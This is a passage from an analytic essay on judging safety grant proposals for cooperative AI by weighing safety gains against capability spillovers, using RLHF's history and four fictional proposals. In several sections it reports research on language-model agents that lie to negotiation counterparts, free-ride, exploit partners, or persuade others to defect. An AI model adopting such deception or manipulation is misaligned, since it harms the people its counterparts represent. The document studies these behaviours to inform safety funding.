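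The measurements that Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend would have led to the opposite conclusion. Ouyang and colleagues found that training on feedback lowered GPT-3's scores on several public benchmarks, including tests of reading comprehension and translation. They removed most of this loss, which they called an alignment tax, by mixing in updates that kept the model good at predicting ordinary text, but it still trailed GPT-3 on three of the benchmarks. A reviewer who looked only at these scores would have seen a large safety gain with almost no capability gain, or even a small loss, and the project would have passed even the strictest rule against externalities.

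Human raters preferred the largest InstructGPT to the GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that InstructGPT's training made models more helpful to customers than a hundredfold increase in size would have. The training seems to have made abilities that GPT-3 already had much easier to use. That is a capabilities externality if an assessor counts usefulness, and an assessor who worries about investment and competition has to count it.

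A separate problem was that following instructions is a dual-use skill. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when instructed to be respectful, but it was much more toxic than GPT-3 when instructed to be toxic. A reviewer could have learned this before release by testing one extra prompt that asked for harmful output.

### Christiano's assessment and the replies

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his work on the method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He argued that researchers can't make much progress on harder alignment problems until they have built basic solutions and seen how they fail. Several other proposals, including debate between AI systems, also need a model that learns from expensive human judgments. He recalled that before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought training on such judgments was impractical.

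He thought the harm was small. In a footnote added later, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. He also argued that avoiding RLHF would not have gained much time, because people would have underestimated AI for longer and progress would then have jumped when they found out how capable the models were.

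The main critic in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* disagreed about the size of RLHF's effect. This commenter thought that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and had affected AI research like an extra $10 billion of investment, and attributed at least half of that effect to RLHF. Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was a free, easy-to-use chatbot that showed the public how good language models had become. He thought supervised training on good conversations would have had a very similar effect.

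Christiano said he could probably accept the $10 billion once he realised that the critic was counting all investment in AI, which the critic guessed at $200–500 billion for 2023. They remained further apart on time:

| Estimate | Source | Powerful AI arrives earlier by |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's work on RLHF and language models, 2017–2020 | Christiano | A few days |
| Release of ChatGPT | Christiano | 1–4 weeks |
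| Release of ChatGPT | Main critic | About 8–16 weeks |

If RLHF accounted for half of the critic's estimate, it brought powerful AI forward by about four to eight weeks. All of these figures are guesses, and they cover different things. Christiano's estimate of a few days is for his own contribution, while the estimates for ChatGPT include the effect of OpenAI's decision to release it free to everyone. In the earlier LessWrong exchange about externalities, the critic of the strict rule noted that Anthropic had trained a similar chatbot and used it for research without publicizing it. On this view, people who want to slow the race should object to the release, not to the safety research behind it.

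The commenters found some evidence on whether supervised training would have been enough. In 2022, OpenAI sold two related models, text-davinci-002, which it had tuned on the outputs that human reviewers rated highest, and text-davinci-003, which it had trained by reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons in which text-davinci-003 was better by a real but modest amount. This resembles a before-and-after test, but the models may also have differed in their underlying data.

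Average quality may be the wrong thing to compare. Another commenter suspected that RLHF adds little to good answers but does more to prevent bad ones, which matters a great deal to a company deciding whether to launch a product. The main critic thought Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved erratically after its launch in early 2023, showed what happens without RLHF. But the claim that Microsoft hadn't used RLHF was an outsider's guess, and one participant blamed poor training instead. It is therefore still unclear how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT's success.

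Christiano's most damaging concession was about the benefits of RLHF. He had expected methods that build on it, such as debate, to start working on fairly small language models, but he was off by about two orders of magnitude. He said the most convincing argument against the work's impact was that safety researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF. Companies gained capabilities as soon as they adopted the method, while much of the promised safety gain depended on follow-up research that wasn't yet feasible. A proposal whose benefits depend on later work has the same weakness.

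### Would someone else have done it?

Replaceability, *r*, is the probability that others would soon have produced the same capability gain anyway. It reduces the capability gain for which a project is responsible, so the formula becomes

net value = ΔS − λ(1 − *r*)ΔC

Suppose method X has a safety gain of 10 and a capability gain of 2, and an assessor's λ is 6. Without replaceability, X is worth 10 − 12 = −2. If *r* is 0.5, X is worth 10 − 6 = 4 and the assessor approves it.

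But the safety gain may be replaceable too. If the same method produces both gains, and there is a 50% chance that others would have invented it, X is worth 5 − 6 = −1. Replaceability then makes the project less harmful, but not good. It makes a harmful project good only if others would have delivered the capability gain without the safety gain.

Safety researchers often put *r* close to 1. *Considerations for trading off capabilities and safety impacts of AI research* makes the best case for this, arguing that someone else will probably do the work within about six months. Its author had avoided several ambitious capability projects, and each time someone else completed the project soon afterwards. This is stronger evidence about projects that attract capability researchers than about unusual safety methods, which fewer people are trying to develop.

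The history of RLHF supports both sides. Ziegler and colleagues noted in 2019 that another group was already training a summariser with a reward learned from human judgments, so the idea was not OpenAI's alone. Others took much longer to build RLHF into a large commercial model. About two and a half years passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and according to the main critic, the only other leading laboratory with an RLHF system by then was Anthropic, where many of the same people worked. An assessor who asked only whether others had the idea would have overestimated *r*.

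One commenter argued to Christiano that his work on RLHF either made no difference, because others would have developed it anyway, or did harm by advancing capabilities. Christiano answered that doing something sooner matters, and that this is the main effect of most work in science and engineering. He said one would have to weigh any harm from advancing capabilities against the benefits. His answer is sound, but it applies to harms as well, so a researcher who claims credit for making models safer a year early must also accept blame for making them more useful sooner.

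The main critic remembered safety researchers arguing both that RLHF wouldn't happen without them and that it wouldn't do much for commercial AI. A reviewer can guard against this kind of inconsistency by asking applicants to use the same *r* for both gains or explain why the figures differ. One reason to insist comes from a comment on *A note about differential technological development*, which warns that such judgments are vague enough to support any conclusion and that researchers will want to conclude that their own work is good.

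Small accelerations can also add up. Christiano guessed that he was among the 100 people who had done most to speed up AI progress, but not among the top ten. If each of those 100 people had brought powerful AI forward by three days, the total would be 300 days. The true sum would be smaller, since the contributions overlap and many would be below his. Still, the total could matter even though each person's few days hardly would, so a funder that supports 50 projects should estimate their combined effect as well as judging each one.

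*r* also depends on who is deciding. For one researcher, "someone else" includes every other safety researcher, but for a funder setting a rule for the whole field, it doesn't. If everyone worried about AI risk had stayed away from RLHF, Anthropic's version might not have existed either, and the wait could have been longer than any one of them would have predicted.

### Research with little visible effect on capabilities

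Adversarial robustness is the usual example of safety research without this problem, because adversarial training makes image classifiers less accurate on ordinary images. The defender of the strict rule in the earlier LessWrong exchange relied on this result, but added that if robustness research ever became the best way to raise ImageNet accuracy, capability researchers would flood into the area and safety researchers should work on something else.

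The loss of accuracy is only limited reassurance, because RLHF also lowered benchmark scores at first. An assessor relying on that evidence alone would have cleared both methods. But people strongly preferred InstructGPT's answers, which gave OpenAI a strong reason to reduce the benchmark losses and sell the model. A classifier that makes more mistakes on ordinary photographs is harder to sell, unless the buyer expects attacks.

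Robustness research has had a small effect on capabilities so far, perhaps partly because the problem is hard. It might have had a larger effect if it had been more successful, since reliable systems are easier to sell. Ren and colleagues found that more capable chat models tended to be somewhat easier to jailbreak, which suggests that scale alone doesn't solve the problem. That is a good reason to fund the research, but a successful method could still have a commercial effect.

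Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is another supposedly safe area. The defender couldn't name any leading model that had become more accurate because of it. Another participant thought this could change, and linked a December 2022 paper on a new model architecture as a possible early sign. An idea can influence a design without anybody recording it, so the lack of known examples is weak evidence that a young field doesn't advance capabilities.

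### Small grants and very large budgets

A funder might conclude that its projects are too small to matter. The Cooperative AI Foundation put its median grant at close to £150,000 (roughly $200,000), with grants ranging from £10,000 to £385,000. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon together planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, which is equivalent to a median grant about every nine seconds.

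The comparison mixes two kinds of spending. Capital spending pays mostly for buildings, computer chips and the like, while a research grant pays for findings that others can copy for free. RLHF is an example of a method that changed a lot with little additional computing power. Training the largest InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. That figure leaves out the cost of the human feedback.

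Large budgets also make a good idea more valuable. If a published method made the four companies' spending 0.001% more productive, the gain would be worth about $7 million, or 36 times the grant that paid for it. Most projects will have no such effect, but a funder can't rule it out by comparing the grant with the companies' budgets.

A $200,000 grant can matter for safety because very few people may be working on the particular problem, and it can matter for capabilities for the same reason. Anyone who dismisses the sum as too small to advance capabilities might also have to dismiss it as too small to advance safety. The useful figure is therefore how much companies already spend on the problem the project addresses. They probably spend a great deal on designing better agent teams and much less on protecting strangers from those agents.

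### Which multi-agent research companies already do

Companies already build systems in which one agent divides a job among other agents and combines the results. A software team might use such a system to write a program, test it and look for security holes. All the agents work for the same customer, who gets the whole benefit if they coordinate better. The developer can charge for that benefit, so it has a strong reason to solve coordination problems itself.

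Agents with conflicting principals, meaning agents that act for people or firms with different interests, don't automatically lack funding. A seller will pay for an agent that gets higher prices, even though its counterpart works for someone else. Companies are less likely to pay for protections whose benefits go mostly to the other side:

| Research | Who benefits | Is a company likely to fund it? |
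|---|---|---|
| Dividing one customer's job among many agents | The customer | Yes |
| Bargaining harder for one side | That side | Yes |
| Detecting collusion between sellers' agents | Buyers, in small amounts each | Rarely |
| Stopping an agent from lying to counterparties | Counterparties, and its owner if honesty wins business | Sometimes |

An online marketplace is an important exception. It earns money from both buyers and sellers and could lose both if its agents cheat, so it may well pay for honesty rules. A funder should check who already has a financial interest in solving a problem before assuming that it is neglected.

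The foundation's guidance favours the lower half of the table. The foundation prefers research on agents with different objectives, generally excludes work on aligning one agent with one person, and gives coordination between autonomous vehicles as an example of an application too narrow to excite it. In the upper half, *r* is high, so a grant there adds little to capabilities or to anything else.

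Neglect is less reassuring for the lower half. RLHF was neglected in 2017, when most researchers thought it impractical, and it would probably have passed a rule against funding work that others were about to do. Being early gave it the chance to do both good and harm. An honesty method for negotiating agents could follow the same path if firms found that customers trust honest agents with larger purchases. Firms would then adopt it quickly, and any gains in planning or persuasion from the training would spread with it.

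## Four cooperation proposals assessed step by step

Reviewers have to decide on a proposal long before anyone knows who will adopt its methods. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Assessment Criteria* lists five questions for them: whether the results would matter, whether the team is likely to succeed, whether very similar work would happen soon anyway, whether the project might do harm (for example by "contributing to development of more dangerous systems"), and whether the cost is reasonable. A gain in general capabilities could count as harm, but the criteria don't explain how to weigh it against the benefits. The four proposals assessed below are fictional but resemble real projects in size and subject.

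### Proposal A: a negotiation benchmark

The team will write 40 negotiation scenarios in which the two sides' interests partly conflict and each side has private information. It will test 30 language models in every role, against each other and against people. It will publish the scenarios, the scoring code and a ranking.

The safety claim is that developers can't fix uncooperative agents until someone measures how those agents behave. The Cooperative AI Foundation accepted a similar argument when it gave Natasha Jaques and Sergey Levine $450,000 to study cooperation and negotiation in language models. Their plan included a benchmark covering negotiation, deception, modelling other agents and moral reasoning.

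The project trains no model, so its direct effect on general capabilities is close to zero. The indirect effect depends on whether developers train for the benchmark, which they may well do. The foundation also paid for a 2023 contest on cooperation among learning agents, which drew 672 submissions from 117 teams for a $10,000 prize pool.

In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) built one bargaining environment and used it both to compare five frontier models over 15,000 negotiations and to train models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Imitating example negotiations roughly doubled the share of the surplus that the small models captured, but they closed fewer deals. Reinforcement learning then brought back the deals but reduced their share somewhat. Anyone could likewise use the fictional team's scenarios for both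 evaluation and training.

The main dual-use risk is a ranking that rewards the wrong skill, such as lying. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui et al., 2026) adapted scenarios from business-school courses and scored the total value of a deal separately from each side's share of it. In matches between different models, agents that lied more than their opponents took a slightly larger share. A difference of one standard deviation in lying was associated with a gain of about 1.9 percentage points. Some models also lied more often when price was the only issue. OpenAI's o4-mini lied in 6.4% of negotiations over several issues and 46.8% of those over price alone, according to the language model that judged the transcripts. A ranking based on price alone would therefore slightly favour models that lie and give them more opportunities to do so.

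A correlation test across models would probably show that the team's headline score rises with general capability. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found a correlation of 0.93 between models' scores on the exam-question benchmark MMLU and a composite score for bargaining success. *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025) also found that models with better benchmark results generally got better prices, with some exceptions. Even the total value of deals may rise with capability. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining, concluded that more capable models realise more of the available surplus.

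Honesty seems to follow capability less closely. In PieArena's job-offer scenario, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro each created more value when playing against themselves than pairs of trained students did. But in matches against other models, Grok 4 lied about 11.3% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro about 39.9%. A team that mainly measured restraint and honesty would be tracking traits that ordinary progress is less likely to improve.

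The team should also keep weak models in its sample. Zhu and colleagues started with 326 models and screened them down to 13 that could negotiate reliably. Among 13 models, a rank correlation of 0.4 has a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 0.8, so a reviewer could learn almost nothing from it.

The project doesn't change any model, so a before-and-after test, which measures a model with and without a method, doesn't obviously apply. But the team could train one small model on half of the benchmark's scenarios, then test it on the other half, on general benchmarks and on deception. That would show how a model changes when a developer trains it for the benchmark.

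The reviewer still has to judge whether the field needs another negotiation benchmark and whether the scenarios resemble negotiations that matter. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (2026) found no single best approach and concluded that the evaluation's assumptions partly determine which behaviour looks effective.

### Proposal B: reinforcement learning on many multi-agent tasks

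The team will train an 8-billion-parameter language model on 50 multi-agent tasks, including bargaining, sharing a resource and dividing up work. The model will play with copies of itself, and each copy will earn a reward for its own result. The team expects the variety of tasks to teach the agents to cooperate with strangers. It will release the code and the trained model.

The safety claim is weak as it stands, because rewarding each copy for its own result can teach the copies not to cooperate. Piche and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning made language-model agents opportunistic even though the models started with cooperative tendencies. Variety might prevent this, but the team would have to show that it does.

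General capabilities would probably rise. In SPIRAL, the self-play study described earlier, Liu and colleagues measured average gains of 1.4 to 10.5 points on eight general benchmarks. *Stratagem* (2026), which also trained models by self-play on games, reports consistent gains in mathematics, general knowledge and programming.

SPIRAL also provides some evidence of a dual-use effect. It tested its smallest model against Gemini 2.0 Flash in Truth and Deception, a game the model had not trained on. The model won 49.6% of games before self-play and 84.0% afterwards. But the instruction-tuned version of the same model won 75.5% without self-play, so only 8.5 points of the 34.4-point gain go beyond what a developer would already have. A reviewer who saw only the before-and-after comparison would greatly overestimate the project's contribution.

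A correlation test could show that some of the 50 tasks mostly measure planning, which bigger models will do better anyway, but measuring the effect of this training requires the three-version test. The team should start that test from an instruction-tuned model, as companies do, because a base model would probably exaggerate the gain.

The capability gain could work against the safety goal. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that reasoning models contributed less to a common pot than conventional ones. If training on 50 tasks improves reasoning more than willingness to cooperate, the agents might get better at noticing when free-riding benefits them. The before-and-after test should therefore include a game with a known last round, where an agent can betray its partner without retaliation.

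Whether others would do the work is a matter of judgement. SPIRAL appeared in June 2025, MARSHAL followed about four months later with cooperative games, and Stratagem appeared in April 2026. If the team plans to do much the same with more tasks, somebody else will probably do it soon. If it has a new kind of reward that nobody else is trying, the project may cause both its benefits and its harms much sooner.

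### Proposal C: a theory of credible commitment

Two theorists will work out which kinds of commitment help agents with conflicting interests reach deals and which kinds help them extort each other. They will check their results in simulations that use simple learning programs and no language models, then publish their proofs and simulation code.

Projects like this are a substantial part of the foundation's portfolio. It gave $500,000 to Vincent Conitzer's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University for work on decision and game theory, and $140,000 to a Harvard team studying how a leader who commits to a strategy first can get others to cooperate.

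The theorists claim that agents often fail to cooperate because they can't trust each other's promises. For example, in one prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. If Ann commits to cooperating whatever Ben does, he gets 5 by defecting instead of 3 by cooperating, so her promise doesn't help. If she instead promises to cooperate only if Ben makes the same promise, and to defect otherwise, he gets 3 by promising and at most 1 by refusing.

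*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) traces both results to earlier work in game theory. It also notes that conditional promises face a practical obstacle, since they can require agents to reveal their strategies or source code.

The theory would have almost no effect on general capabilities. A proof about promises doesn't make a model better at mathematics, and the simulations use programs too simple to matter. But the dual-use risk may be the largest of the four, because threats work by the same mechanism as promises. Hammond and colleagues give a good example of the benefit, an AI system that others can trust with private information because it has committed to erasing that information. They also warn that commitment can enable extortion and brinkmanship, and can make it impossible to reverse course when the stakes are high.

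Being able to see inside another agent has a similar problem. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) summarises research in which agents can simulate each other at a cost. This can lead to cooperation if distrust is the only barrier, but it can also lower welfare by making new threats possible. The paper also describes "safe Pareto improvements", restrictions on commitments that can't make any party worse off. A reviewer could ask the theorists to aim for such guarantees, which would protect a possible victim better than a high average payoff in simulations.

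The correlation test is useless here because a theorem has no benchmark score. The before-and-after test becomes useful once somebody gives the mechanism to language models, as *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) has done. Its agents negotiated which tiles in a game each would cover for the other. In some versions a program enforced the agreement, and in another a judge interpreted it. An assessor could compare such agents with and without contracts, and record how often one side ends up worse off than it would be without a deal.

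The hardest judgement is whether real agents would use such mechanisms more for promises or for threats. The answer depends on who gets the mechanisms and what laws apply to them, so neither the proofs nor the simulations can settle it.

### Proposal D: fine-tuning against exploitation

The team will fine-tune an open-weight language model on examples in which an agent notices a partner's mistake and chooses not to exploit it. The team will then test the model in unfamiliar negotiations where exploiting a mistake would benefit it. They will publish the training recipe and the model's scores on general benchmarks before and after fine-tuning.

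The safety claim is specific and easy to test. It also targets willingness, which differed between companies in the studies described earlier and didn't reliably rise with capability. The team could see whether the same is true of willingness to exploit mistakes by testing whether its own measure correlates with capability. It should first check that the weak models noticed the mistakes.

General capabilities would probably change little. Hsing and colleagues saw little change when they fine-tuned a model on arguments for cooperation, but their test could have missed a gain of a few points. A reviewer should therefore expect any effect to be small, but not assume there is none.

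A bigger concern is that such a model might be easy to cheat. Hsing and colleagues kept only training examples in which the agent cooperated regardless of what its opponent did, removing any that involved retaliation. A negotiator trained that way might keep making concessions to a partner who takes advantage of it. Hsing and colleagues say it is unclear whether their results would hold against opponents who deceive strategically. Piche and colleagues' method may be safer because it also teaches agents to punish defectors. The fictional team could include training examples in which the agent refuses a bad deal, and measure what the model loses to a hostile counterpart.

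Hsing and colleagues also used the same steps to produce an agent that talked others into defecting. In teams of ten or fifteen, a single cooperative agent raised cooperation to between 98% and 100%, compared with 40% to 60% without it. They didn't test whether defection spreads as easily in large teams, but a reviewer should assume that it might. Proposal D carries less of this risk if its examples show an agent being fair and leave out speeches that persuade others.

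Later training might undo the effect. Mia Taylor at the Center on Long-Term Risk is studying a related question with £74,344 (roughly $100,000) from the Cooperative AI Foundation. She is investigating whether showing a model more behaviour that fits a goal makes it more likely to acquire that goal during later reinforcement learning, and she focuses on goals that concern other agents, such as spite. The fictional team could add a short version of this test by training its finished model to bargain and then measuring exploitation again.

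What counts as exploitation is a matter of judgement. Most people would object to an agent that buys a $400 machine for $40 because the seller left out a zero, but fewer would object to one that offers a little above the seller's minimum price. If the team draws the line too strictly, companies won't use the model and the safety gain will be limited to the laboratory.

### Ranking proposals B and D

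Suppose a funder can afford only one of the two projects that train models. The net-value formula now needs the chance that a project works and the chance that others reuse its method:

net value = *p*·S − λ·*u*·C·(1 − *r*)

Here *p* is the chance of success, S is the safety gain if the project succeeds, *u* is the chance of reuse and C is the capability gain. As before, λ is the exchange rate and *r* is replaceability. All the numbers below are illustrative.

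| | *p* | S | *u* | C | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: training on many tasks | 0.5 | 8 | 0.6 | 6 | 0.7 |
| D: fine-tuning against exploitation | 0.4 | 6 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.9 |

A C of 6 for proposal B is about the midpoint of SPIRAL's range. The figures give

B: 0.5 × 8 − λ × 0.6 × 6 × 0.3 = 4 − 1.08λ

D: 0.4 × 6 − λ × 0.2 × 1 × 0.1 = 2.4 − 0.02λ

B is worth more only if 1.6 > 1.06λ, so λ must be below about 1.5. If B's replaceability is 0.2 instead of 0.7, its value falls to 4 − 2.88λ, and it ranks first only if λ is below about 0.56.

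| λ | B, with *r* = 0.7 | B, with *r* = 0.2 | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.40 |
| 0.5 | 3.46 | 2.56 | 2.39 |
| 1 | 2.92 | 1.12 | 2.38 |
| 2 | 1.84 | −1.76 | 2.36 |
| 4 | −0.32 | −7.52 | 2.32 |

Two reviewers who agree about every experimental result can therefore reach opposite decisions. At λ = 1, a reviewer prefers B if they think others will soon do the same training, and D if they think others won't. B is better than doing nothing if λ is below 3.7 in the first case, but only if λ is below 1.4 in the second.

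Changing one assumption at a time shows which ones matter:

| Change to the figures | B ranks first if λ is below |
|---|---|
| None | 1.5 |
| B's replaceability is 0.9 | 4.7 |
| B's replaceability is 0.2 | 0.56 |
| B's capability gain is 2 | 4.7 |
| B's capability gain is 10 | 0.90 |
| B's chance of success is 0.4 | 0.75 |
| B's chance of success is 0.3 | Never, for positive λ |
| D's replaceability is 0 | 1.8 |

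A before-and-after test can measure B's capability gain, and a pilot study can improve the estimate of its chance of success. The ranking depends on *r* and λ, but no benchmark measures them. The two reviewers would still disagree even if C were measured perfectly.

The formula discounts only the capability gain for replaceability, although others might have produced the safety gain too. Applying the same 0.7 to B's safety gain reduces it from 4 to 1.2. D's safety gain may be harder to replace, because companies have less reason to train agents to give up a profit. If the chance that others would produce it is 0.3, D's discounted safety gain is 1.68, and D ranks first for every λ ≥ 0. B could still rank first if that chance were above 0.5 and λ were low enough.

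These values also don't account for cost. If B cost $450,000, like the Jaques and Levine grant, and D cost $100,000, like Taylor's, then B would be worth about 0.65 per $100,000 at λ = 1, and D about 2.4. A funder with enough money could still support both, since each has a positive value.

### Adding dual-use harm

Proposal C shows what the formula leaves out. Its capability gain is near zero, so its net value is simply *p*·S, however useful its theorems are to an extortionist. An assessor can either subtract the expected harm from S or add a separate term:

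net value = *p*·S − λ·*u*·C·(1 − *r*) − *u*·H·(1 − *r*)

H is the harm from dual-use skills if others reuse the method, measured in the same units as S. This version assumes the dual-use skills are as replaceable as the capability gain, which may be wrong.

Suppose H is 3 for both B and D. B's value becomes 3.46 − 1.08λ and D's becomes 2.34 − 0.02λ, so B ranks first only if λ is below about 1.06. If B's replaceability is 0.2, the limit drops to about 0.08. A funder who worries very little about faster AI progress could therefore prefer D because of deception alone. Keeping the terms separate makes that reason visible, but an assessor who has already subtracted the harm from S must leave out H to avoid counting the harm twice.

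### Changing a proposal

A reviewer can often suggest a better version of a risky project. For proposal B, using fewer tasks may not reduce the risk much. In SPIRAL, the smallest model gained 9.4 points from training on a simplified poker game alone, compared with 10.5 from training on all three games. Changing the aim would probably help more. The team could take agents that other groups have already trained by self-play and study when they start to betray their partners.

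If this narrower version has half the safety gain and a capability gain of 1, its value is 0.5 × 4 − λ × 0.6 × 1 × 0.3 = 2 − 0.18λ, which is better than the original only if λ is above about 2.2. Narrowing a project usually reduces its benefit, so a funder who gives capability gains little weight shouldn't insist on narrowing.

Staged release reduces the chance of reuse, *u*. The team could publish its safety results first, give the code to a few other safety groups, and decide later whether to release the trained model. If this halves *u* to 0.3 but lowers the safety gain from 8 to 7, because fewer researchers can build on the work, B is worth 3.5 − 0.54λ. That is an improvement if λ is above about 0.93. Staged release works badly when the main finding can be stated in a sentence, since keeping the code private won't stop others from trying the idea. For the negotiation benchmark, the team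 could keep some scenarios private so developers can't train on all of them.

The funder can also pay in stages. Schmidt Sciences pays for large multi-year projects as a series of one-year gifts, and makes later gifts depend on progress. It could require the three-version test on a small model in the first year, and release the second year's money only if the capability gain stays below a limit the team accepted at the start.

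Each proposal should report a safety metric and a capability metric together where both exist. A should report honesty and restraint alongside the bargaining score and each model's general capability. B and D should report results for the original model, the control and the trained model, including how often each one deceives. C has no model to test, but it can state for each theorem whether any party could end up worse off than with no agreement.

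### Why applicants understate spillovers

Teams that want a safety grant have a reason to understate their effect on capabilities, and the safest way to do so is to overstate their replaceability, *r*. At λ = 2, B's value is 1.84 and D's is 2.36, so D wins. If B's team claims that *r* is 0.9 instead of 0.7, B's value rises to 3.28 and B wins, and nobody could prove the claim wrong. Reporting a capability gain of 3 instead of 6 would also win the grant, but a benchmark run would eventually expose the false figure. The funder should therefore estimate *r* itself, set λ before reading any proposals, and use the same λ for all of them.

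Most of this bias needn't be dishonest, since a team that has spent years on cooperation naturally sees better planning as a step towards cooperation. Publishing also rewards describing the same work differently. The SPIRAL paper leads with improvements in reasoning, and Zhu and colleagues offer PieArena as a platform for "capability improvement" as well as for research on behaviour. A reviewer could ask applicants for the abstract they would submit to a machine-learning conference and compare it with the grant proposal.

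If a funder rejects every team that admits a spillover, applicants will learn not to look for one. A team that reports a 2-point capability gain and a plan for limiting it should be rated above one that reports nothing and has run no test. The funder can also record teams' predictions and compare them with later test results. If ten earlier teams predicted an average gain of 1 point and independent tests found 3, the next team that predicts 1 will probably produce a gain of about 3.

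### When a formal assessment costs more than it is worth

An independent test is worth paying for only if it might change the decision. Suppose the test costs $10,000 and the grant is $200,000, about the foundation's median. If the only loss from a bad grant is the money, the test pays for itself when it has more than a 5% chance of stopping a grant that would otherwise be wasted. The chance can be lower for proposal B, because a bad grant could also spread a harmful method.

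A benchmark run for the commitment theory would have almost no chance of changing anything, and the money would be better spent on having a game theorist look for ways to turn each promise into a threat. The benchmark proposal needs a correlation test, which adds little expense because the team will run the models anyway. The fine-tuning proposal needs the general benchmarks already planned, plus a control and a test of how easily others can cheat the model.

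For very small grants, a short written answer about who might reuse the project's method makes more sense than a $10,000 assessment. The foundation once gave £10,000 to a project on opponent shaping, in which an agent acts to steer how its opponents learn, and the assessment would have cost most of that sum again. But a cheap project can still produce a widely useful training method, and a reviewer who expects that should pay for the assessment anyway.

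The Cooperative AI Foundation's two-stage application process already suits this approach. In its 2025 round, it asked for a pre-proposal of at most two pages and invited only a small number of applicants to write a full proposal. At the first stage, a reviewer could ask whether the project trains a model or publishes a way to train one, and whether its results would help an agent win at someone else's expense. Proposals with a clear "no" to both questions could skip the formula. The others could go through it at the second stage, when few enough remain to check the figures properly.
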